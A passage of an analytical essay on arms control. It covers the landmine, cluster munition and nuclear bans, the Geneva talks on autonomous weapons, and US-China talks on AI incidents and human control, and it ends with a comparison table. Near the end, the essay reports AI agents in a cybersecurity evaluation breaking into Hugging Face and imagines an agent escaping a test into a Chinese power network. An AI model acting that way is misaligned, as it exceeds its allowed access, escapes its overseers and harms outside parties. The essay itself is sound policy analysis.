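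Even so, the United States behaved for two decades much as a member of the treaty would. It produced no new antipersonnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave none to other countries until it supplied Ukraine in 2024 (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, argues that campaigners and sympathetic politicians exploited the gap between what American officials said about civilian suffering and what they did. Officials tried to reduce the criticism with gradual concessions, but each one made the remaining exceptions harder to defend. Another possible explanation is that the United States was mostly fighting insurgents in those years and had little use for minefields.

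### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground much like mines. Israel fired very large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in the last days of its 2006 war with Hezbollah, and people returning home found unexploded bomblets in their gardens and orchards.

In November 2006, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, so Norway started separate talks. The resulting Convention on Cluster Munitions opened for signature in December 2008, and 94 states signed it in Oslo. The British mine-clearance charity MAG (2026) says the landmine ban inspired the convention.

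The burden of proof mattered even more this time. The draft definition covered every cluster munition, and governments that wanted an exception had to argue for it. Several, including Britain, defended a newer bomblet, the M85, which was supposed to destroy itself if it failed to explode. The makers claimed only about 1% would remain dangerous, but researchers who examined strikes in Lebanon found a failure rate closer to 10%. During the final negotiations, Prime Minister Gordon Brown overrode military objections and gave up Britain's remaining types of cluster munition.

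The convention still exempts weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, provided each submunition is fairly heavy, can find a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation devices. These criteria follow from the harm the campaigners described, but they also let several European armies keep expensive antitank shells. Another article allows members to fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions, which mattered to NATO governments.

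More than 110 states belong to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas have not joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

### The nuclear ban

A group of non-nuclear states and campaigners, frustrated that the nuclear powers were not disarming under the NPT, tried the same approach on nuclear weapons. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, doctors, scientists and aid agencies explained what a nuclear explosion would do to a city and how little help anyone could give. The supporters then took their case to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted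 against it.

The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. Members may not make, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their soil. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member. On the day of the vote to adopt the treaty, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join, because the ban was incompatible with nuclear deterrence.

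Campaigners for the nuclear ban had no equivalent of the brigadier's study or the tests in Lebanon. The nuclear powers agreed that nuclear war would be a humanitarian disaster, but argued that the threat of it kept the peace. More evidence about burns and radiation could not settle whether deterrence worked, and might even strengthen the case for it.

The nuclear ban is also limited evidence about motives, because its members gave up little by joining except some American goodwill. South Africa and Kazakhstan once had nuclear weapons on their territory but had given them up long before, and most other members had already renounced them under the NPT. The landmine and cluster munition bans required more of their members, many of which had to destroy weapons that their armies were keeping for use.

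### What the bans achieved

Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines. Members of the cluster munitions convention have destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions containing nearly 180 million bomblets. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, while *Understanding Landmines*, from the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, lists twelve producers as of 2025. Open trade in the mines almost stopped, though American deliveries to Ukraine were a significant exception.

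The effect on casualties is harder to establish. Monitors recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and well under 4,000 in 2013, although they probably missed more victims in 1999. These counts include casualties from other unexploded weapons as well as antipersonnel mines. Several wars also ended in that period, and donors might have funded clearance without a treaty, since the largest donor was the United States, which has not joined it.

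Casualties have since risen, reaching 6,929 in 2025, 84% of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty, accounted for just over half of the casualties. Many of the Syrian victims were returning home after the war. Armed groups also laid mines in about a dozen countries, and stigma is unlikely to deter groups that do not care about their international reputation.

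American officials have long objected to the treaty's ban on the grounds that most of the lasting harm comes from mines that stay live, so states could instead require mines to shut themselves off. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's policy for the Department of War (2025) follows this reasoning. It allows American commanders to use mines anywhere in the world, but only if the mines self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them. Campaigners answer that these mechanisms often fail, and the experience with the M85 gives them some support. Even a mine that works as designed injures people who step on it before it self-destructs.

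The United States and Israel's 2026 war with Iran gave mixed evidence about the stigma. In March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on antitank mines photographed near an Iranian missile site outside Shiraz. Among the countries fighting, only the United States was known to have mines of that type. The landmine treaty would not have prohibited them. But one American system, Gator, scatters antitank and antipersonnel mines together, and Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked whether American forces had used it.

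That same month Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, condemned Iran for firing cluster munitions, which he called an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) points out that American policy still allows them. His remark shows that the campaigners' description of the weapon has reached the American military. It is weak evidence of restraint, because he could condemn Iran without the United States giving up its own cluster munitions.

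### The exits of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania was the first country to leave either ban. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to quit the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuania had no cluster munitions at the time, but its government said that Russia used them and that Lithuania should not deny itself a weapon it might need for its defence.

Less than two weeks later, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five governments cited the threat from Russia. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

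Finland and Poland are preparing to make mines again. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports that the Finnish armed forces want to buy a million mines from Finnish companies for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012. In Poland, the army is consulting manufacturers, and one in Bydgoszcz hopes to make millions of mines, according to Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* (2026).

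Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing country is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and the other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. Monitors have since found that Ukraine has been using antipersonnel mines, as Russia has done on a large scale since 2022.

### Did the norm fail, or did the danger grow?

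The departing states told the other members that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed their security. All five border Russia, which supports their explanation. Lebanon has joined since the exits began, and the treaty now has 162 members.

The five waited more than three years after the invasion began, so the invasion alone does not explain the timing. Russian minefields had meanwhile helped stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which made it much harder to argue that mines were useless. By early 2025, many European governments were also less confident that the United States would defend them.

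But the treaty prohibits mines "under any circumstances", a phrase its drafters took from the Chemical Weapons Convention so that the ban would hold in wartime. At the launch of the 2025 Landmine Monitor, recorded in UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), the campaign's researchers accepted that the five withdrawals were legal but called them a retreat from the norm. They have a point, because a state that leaves when it fears invasion is not bound when the ban matters most. Finland resisted joining for years because of its long border with Russia, so its commitment may always have been conditional.

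Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued in 2025 that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines and make it easier for others to use them. This position was easier for Norway to take than for Finland, because Norway's border with Russia runs for about 200 kilometres in the far north, compared with Finland's 1,300. Norway had also hosted the conference that adopted the treaty, so leaving would have embarrassed it more than most members.

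## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026: the humanitarian argument applied to AI

Armies had used landmines for decades before campaigners persuaded most states to ban them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons tried to act earlier. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Few armies relied on such weapons when human rights and disarmament groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. By November 2026, when states met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, armies in several wars were using drones that could do part of the selecting and attacking themselves.

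### A forum where one objection is enough

The talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members failed to agree on a landmine ban in 1996. The convention contains only general rules. Its five protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and each member chooses which protocols to accept. The convention's 128 members still decide by consensus. They last adopted a protocol in 2003 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

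In November 2013 the members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any member can attend (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

The members have argued ever since about what this group may produce. In December 2021, they told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN 2022). Under the 2023 mandate, the group was to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

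### The humanitarian case

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack any military truck it finds in a five-kilometre square over the next hour, and a farmer drives into the square in an old army truck with children in the back. A person watching through a camera might notice the children, but software trained to recognise the truck's outline might not. Hundreds of drones running the same software can all make the same mistake.

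Nobody in this example chose to kill the farmer. The commander chose the square, and the programmers may have finished their work years earlier. War crimes generally require intent, so a court might find no one guilty. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only with "meaningful human control over weapons systems".

The argument from dignity would apply even if the software never made a mistake. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of extrajudicial killings, argued that only a person should decide to kill another person, because a machine cannot grasp what a life is worth. Ten years later Egypt's delegate told the General Assembly that algorithms must never have full control over decisions to kill, according to Computer Weekly. Better technology can't easily answer this argument. It may not persuade a general, since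 an artillery shell can't grasp what a life is worth either, but campaigners reply that a person decided where to aim the shell.

Supporters of a treaty have made security arguments as well as humanitarian ones. A General Assembly resolution of November 2025, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, also warned of an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of these weapons to armed groups.

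### The case against new rules

Russia's delegate made the opposing case at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate said that existing law already covers weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions. States, the delegate said, should decide for themselves how to keep the weapons under human control.

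The laws of war do forbid attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. On this view, the commander in the example broke the law if there was good reason to expect farm trucks in the square, and a new treaty would add little. Jurist reports that most governments at the November conference disagreed, because nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting in mind. They have a point, since the law requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain from an attack, which is difficult without knowing what the weapon will attack.

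Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Software does not panic or seek revenge, and a drone can wait for a clear view when a frightened soldier would shoot. Machines can also react faster than people, which is why warships have since about 1980 carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Autonomy could plausibly save lives in some settings, but there is little public evidence from combat either way.

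A third argument is that rivals would sign a treaty and ignore it. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval may differ only in its software from one that does not, and an army could change that software overnight without a satellite or even an inspector noticing. India made a milder version of this argument in September, saying that states "inhabit different security realities". It also warned against stigmatising new technologies.

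### The rolling text

From 2024 the expert group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the report, states agreed for the first time on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. They also affirmed that the laws of war apply, and that complying with those laws takes human judgment and control.

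In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts of the description required an autonomous weapon's parts to be "functionally integrated", while the final version requires only that they operate together. The chair said the meaning was the same. Sari doubts this, because a sensor might now count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can pass data to an armed drone.

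Another change narrowed the description. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The final version adds that the attack must result in loss of life, so a drone that destroys only equipment might not qualify. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (2025), from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, had warned that a limited treaty would leave some autonomous weapons completely unregulated. It argued that states had refused to take this risk with mines and cluster munitions, although both of those bans left out some weapons.

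Austria, one of the strongest supporters of a treaty, called the result "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. It still accepted the text as a basis for negotiations. By then 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's work, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Most had said this about earlier drafts, before the final cuts.

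### From "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

The members had two main proposals to consider at their Review Conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, the chair of the committee responsible, proposed 30 days spread over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

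The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, and Russia held up the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had done much the same in 2024 (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). Once the talks began, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

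Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then changed in closed meetings:

- By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". A new sentence suggested that the result would mostly "clarify" or "codify" existing law.
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
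- During the night, supporters of a treaty changed this to a "protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". Then they dropped the presumption.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It left open whether the instrument would be binding.
- By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

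Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow permitting any negotiations. The American role is less clear. Løvold also blames the United States, which did prefer voluntary norms, but the final objections he describes were Russian. His account relies partly on what delegates told him, and he clearly wants a treaty.

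The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to work out its instrument, and the members will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". It was at least a small step, since the group's task has grown from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and then to the instrument itself. But Russia or the United States can still block a binding version in 2028.

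CCW members choose which protocols to accept, so Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out of it. It blocked negotiations anyway, which suggests that it expected a treaty to put pressure even on states that did not join. India's worry about stigma suggests that it expected the same.

### Did military value decide the outcome?

In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) reports growing use of autonomous weapons, mainly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa. People apply the label to very different systems. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have added software that can steer the drone through the last part of its flight after the pilot has picked a target. In Gaza, Israel has used AI to suggest targets for officers to approve. Such a system is not an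 autonomous weapon in the CCW's sense because a person still makes the decision.

These wars have given armies a strong reason to resist limits on autonomous weapons, but Russia and the United States were already resisting negotiations in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At an earlier session they had even objected to references to human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. They were then protecting weapons they expected to be useful, and the war in Ukraine has since suggested that they were right.

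The humanitarian argument is also harder to support with evidence for autonomous weapons than it was for landmines. Surgeons could show what mines did to people, but a strike by an autonomous drone leaves much the same wreckage as one by a piloted drone, and armies rarely publish what their software did. Campaigners therefore struggle to show that autonomy itself caused the harm, and governments can keep asking for proof.

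Even if the humanitarian argument is weak, that would not explain why some states accepted it and others did not. In October 2026, France, Germany and Italy joined about 50 states in calling for negotiations, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Military value doesn't fully explain the division either, since these three countries have large arms industries and want modern drones too. They may have found it easy to support negotiations because they could expect Russia to block a treaty.

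Military value still better explains the positions of Russia, the United States and Israel. The difficulty of verification probably mattered less, because the talks broke down over whether to negotiate, before anyone had to design inspections.

### The route through the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty have also taken their case to the UN General Assembly. In 2023 its disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with eight abstentions, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports that the 2024 resolution passed by 161 to 3 and set up talks in New York open to all states. The 2025 vote was 156 to 5. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", with five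 against and nine abstentions.

The vote totals have barely changed, but some of the opponents have. In 2023 the United States voted in favour, while Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted against. In 2026 the five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The 2026 resolution asked for more than the first one, which may partly explain why the United States changed its vote. But American policy had probably changed too. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that in 2025 the United States also opposed two resolutions that only called for more scrutiny of the risks of military AI.

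These resolutions are not binding, but a majority in the Assembly can start treaty negotiations, as it did for the nuclear ban. Supporters could also hold their own conference, as supporters of the landmine ban did. In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), published within hours of the Geneva decision, the campaign group Future of Life Institute called for moving the issue elsewhere.

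Not all states that want a treaty would join talks outside the CCW. South Africa helped lead the landmine negotiations and wanted a negotiating mandate in Geneva, but in September it warned against moving the talks out of the CCW because a second forum could deepen divisions. A treaty negotiated elsewhere might therefore attract far fewer than 163 states.

Such a treaty could still bind the companies and armies of its members, and give officers and lawyers elsewhere a standard of human control to cite. It might also stigmatise the weapons. But the United States refrained from using landmines when it had little use for them, whereas armies now want more autonomy in their drones. Stigma also works best when violations are visible. A photograph can show that an army has laid mines, but not whether a person or a program chose a drone's target, so governments could easily deny using autonomous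 weapons. The main producers may prefer to deal directly with each other anyway, as Trump and Xi did on AI in the same week as the Geneva conference.

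## The United States and China on AI, 2024 to 2026: human control and incident warnings

On 19 November 2026, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing about autonomous weapons, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during an Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. If he is right, the two leading AI powers now have a bilateral rule on military AI. But neither government has explained how it would work, and Beijing does not appear to have confirmed it.

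### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

The two governments first agreed on human control in November 2024. After President Joe Biden met Xi in Lima, the White House said the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in a statement that Lonergan quotes.

This statement covers only the final decision to launch. If AI software analysing radar and satellite data wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president who ordered a strike in response would formally have kept control, but would have had only minutes to check the report. Lonergan sees a risk to stability as both countries build AI into their military decision-making, even if neither hands over the launch decision. Neither government gave up much by agreeing to the statement, since neither seems to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

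Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reported that they had agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, but that two months later the governments had announced few details. In late July China's foreign ministry said it was willing to work with the United States to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI.

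The plans became more specific in September. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two governments warn each other about AI incidents that affect national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent left American controls on chip exports out of the proposal. Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept.

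Xi arrived in Washington that Wednesday for a state visit. When the visit ended on Friday, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not just for systems more capable than people. On Saturday, China's cabinet, the State Council, published almost the same text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

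The two texts differ slightly. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. The Chinese text still called it AI. This may just be a matter of translation, but it is a reason for caution when an American official is the only source for something Xi agreed to.

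### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The reported parts of the speech do not mention a military agreement.

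He announced one ten days later, in a television interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His wording leaves its scope unclear. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this would cover even a ship's gun that shoots down missiles automatically. But he also said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under that last wording, a drone could choose its own targets as long as an officer had ordered the operation.

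It is also unclear what counts as a major operation, or whether a person is "involved" if they only press a button when the software recommends it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The official Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account also covers drug smuggling, online fraud and illegal migration, so Beijing probably did not omit a military agreement for lack of space. Xi may have spoken about human control in general terms, which Bessent then restated as a military rule, or Beijing may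 have agreed to the rule but preferred not to publish it. The State Council confirmed the September agreement within a day, but there seems to be no similar confirmation of this one.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November, as both governments had promised. Bessent said in his speech that they had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but he could have meant only that they had agreed to hold one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming on 17 November. The two governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange. They had discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which would explain why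 both announcements referred to a "next" exchange.

### The reasons each side gave

Bessent mostly framed the risk as one of accidents. In remarks Lonergan quotes, he compared AI to "any cross-border activity" and said it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". In November he said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". After Shenzhen he insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

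But Bessent had spent much of the year warning about China's progress. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Less than two weeks before he proposed the incident channel, he said at an event held by the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*).

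Trump was less interested in new safeguards. Before the September summit, he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

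These remarks suggest that the American government mainly feared losing its lead, and was willing to accept steps against accidents because they would not slow American AI development. There are no private records to test this against, and Bessent could sincerely worry about both accidents and losing the lead. But he proposed nothing that would have required an American company to stop or delay its work.

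American officials may also see the talks as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking to the Chinese shows "where China is going" with AI. She asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She no longer speaks for the government, but other American officials probably think the same way. Remarks like hers give Beijing a reason to reveal as little as possible.

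Xi consistently spoke of human control. According to the Chinese account of the September summit, "AI must be kept under human control" and the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". China had already warned in a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan cites, that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. She adds that Beijing also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's hold on power. Xi may therefore partly mean party control when he speaks of human control.

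China also has a competitive reason to favour restraint. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in making AI chips, and the country that is behind has more to gain from slowing the leader. But China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and Xi's reported remarks do not include a proposal to limit AI development. Trump claimed that leaving AI where it was "is China's position also", and although this is his description rather than Xi's, it fits what the two governments agreed.

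### What may have prompted the talks

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Chow writes that the release made senior people in both countries more concerned about AI. It came a month before the Beijing summit, so it could have helped put AI on the agenda. But this is a reporter's explanation, and he quotes no official who gave Mythos as the reason for the talks.

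In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An incident channel would be for cases much like this one, in which software causes harm that no government ordered. Both companies are American, but the same thing could happen to a network in China. Officials do not seem to have cited the break-in as a reason for the channel, and the break-in came too late to explain why Trump and Xi agreed in May to talk. At most, it may explain why Bessent added an incident channel in September, after earlier reports had mentioned only talks.

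After Shenzhen, Bessent said that cyberattackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He was using the attacks to justify competition with China rather than the agreement he had just described.

Public pressure also grew over the summer. ChinaTechNews reports that the September announcement followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter AI regulation. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda. This may be why the leaders wanted to announce something about AI safety, but it does not seem to have changed what Trump was willing to accept.

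Biden and Xi had already applied the idea of human control to nuclear weapons in 2024, so none of these events of 2026 explains it. The events are more likely to have influenced the incident channel, which is newer.

### What the two governments left out

The announcements set no limits on what either country may build or use. They provide no way for one government to check what the other is doing, and no penalty for keeping an incident secret or letting AI run a military operation.

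On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said after the summit that the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, which is not the company's most advanced. The United States was thus talking to China about accidents while trying to hold it back through export rules that required no Chinese consent.

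Lonergan therefore classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, not arms control. In her view, they could help the rivals understand each other better and reduce the risk of accidental escalation, but would not change the balance of power between them. She sees the Cold War as a partial guide because the rivalry and the technology are different now.

Her article appeared on 6 November, before the Shenzhen meeting. The understanding that Bessent described would go a little further, because a promise not to let AI launch major operations limits military conduct, which is arms control on a broad definition. But armies have little reason to want software to start a major operation without an order, so the promise may rule out something neither side planned to do. It would also be as hard to check as a limit on autonomous drones.

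The incident channel has practical problems too. Berkowitz pointed out that the governments had not said how serious an incident must be before one side uses the channel, or what a warning would contain. In November Bessent said each country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models. But a week later EconoTimes found that it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

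Suppose an AI agent built by an American company escapes from a test and gets into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese engineers may take this intrusion from the United States for an attack by the American government. A quick warning could prevent a dangerous response, but the company would first have to notice the escape and tell Washington. Washington would then have to admit that American software was inside a Chinese power network, and might have to explain how it got in for the warning to be useful. Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe that it was an accident, since a government could send the same message to cover up a deliberate attack.

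If Washington stayed silent instead, Beijing might never learn where the agent came from. During the Cold War, each navy could see when the other's ships came too close, so it knew when to complain, but with AI incidents, the government that caused the problem may be the only one that knows about it.

Military hotlines between the two countries have also failed in past crises because Beijing did not answer. An escaped agent could do a lot of damage in the hours that American officials once spent trying to reach someone in Beijing. Bessent has run the AI talks alongside trade negotiations, which may make the AI talks less vulnerable to quarrels between the armed forces, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt them.

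## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Several rows of this comparison combine agreements that fared differently, and most of the Soviet and Chinese motives it lists are inferred from what those governments did.

| Negotiation | Public framing | Best-supported motive | What it limited | Who stayed out | Monitoring | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Shared catastrophe | Both governments wanted the bomb, though some American drafters were sincerely afraid | Nothing | Soviet Union | International ownership and inspection (proposed) | Talks ended in 1949 |
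| Hotlines and rules at sea, 1963–1998 | Accidents | Accidents | Harassment at sea | China, until 2014 | Each side's own observation | US and Russian navies still met in 2017 |
| Test ban, 1963 | Fallout, the arms race and spread | Mixed: world opinion, China, West Germany, the American lead | Tests in the air, in space and under water | France, China | National technical means | Still in force |
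| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread | Spread | New nuclear states | India, Pakistan, Israel; North Korea left | Inspections in states without the bomb | Still in force |
| Missile treaties, 1972–2010 | Shared danger of nuclear war | A rival's advantage, and cost | Launchers and defences, later warheads | China | Satellites, then inspections as well | Last one expired in 2026 |
| Germ and chemical weapons, 1972 and 1993 | Humanitarian | Low military value, political cost, spread | All possession | Egypt, Israel and North Korea (chemical) | None for germs, inspections for chemicals | Still in force, with serious violations |
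| Mines, cluster munitions, nuclear ban, 1997–2017 | Humanitarian | Humanitarian concern, where the military cost was bearable | All possession, with some exempt types | Most major military powers | Mainly members' own reports | Still in force; five states have left at least one |
| Autonomous weapons, 2013–2026 | Humanitarian | For the main opponents, military value | Nothing yet | Russia and the US resist binding rules | None | Talks continue to 2028 |
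| US and China on AI, 2024–2026 | Accidents and human control | For the US, keeping its lead while reducing accidents cheaply; for China, unclear | At most, machine control of nuclear launches and major operations | Every other country | None | Too early to tell |

The way governments publicly described a threat was a fairly good guide to the kind of agreement that followed. When they talked about accidents, they agreed on messages and safe distances and kept their weapons. When they talked about suffering, they banned the weapons completely, but the countries that relied most on those weapons usually stayed out or cheated. Fear that nuclear weapons would spread led to strict inspections that the nuclear powers did not have to accept. The missile treaties set the most precise limits, and governments left them when they no longer saw an advantage in staying.

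The warning of shared catastrophe is the hardest argument to connect with any result. Leaders invoked it in 1946, when they agreed on nothing, and again during the missile talks, when they were often bargaining for advantage. Since they used it in both successful and failed talks, it can't explain the difference on its own.

No government in these cases clearly gave up a weapon that it thought would keep it ahead of its rivals. American missile defence in 1972 comes closest to an exception, but its supporters doubted that Congress would fund it.

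The most serious rival explanation for these patterns is that states accept agreements that need little monitoring. Governments may have agreed quickly on accidents because nobody had to inspect anything, and fear may have had little to do with it.

### When cheating is not worth it

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly build a new weapon and another state watches it. The second state offers the first a better share of whatever they are disputing, on condition that it does not arm. A deal without inspections is possible if

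δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

where

- δ (delta) is how much a state values the next period compared with this one;
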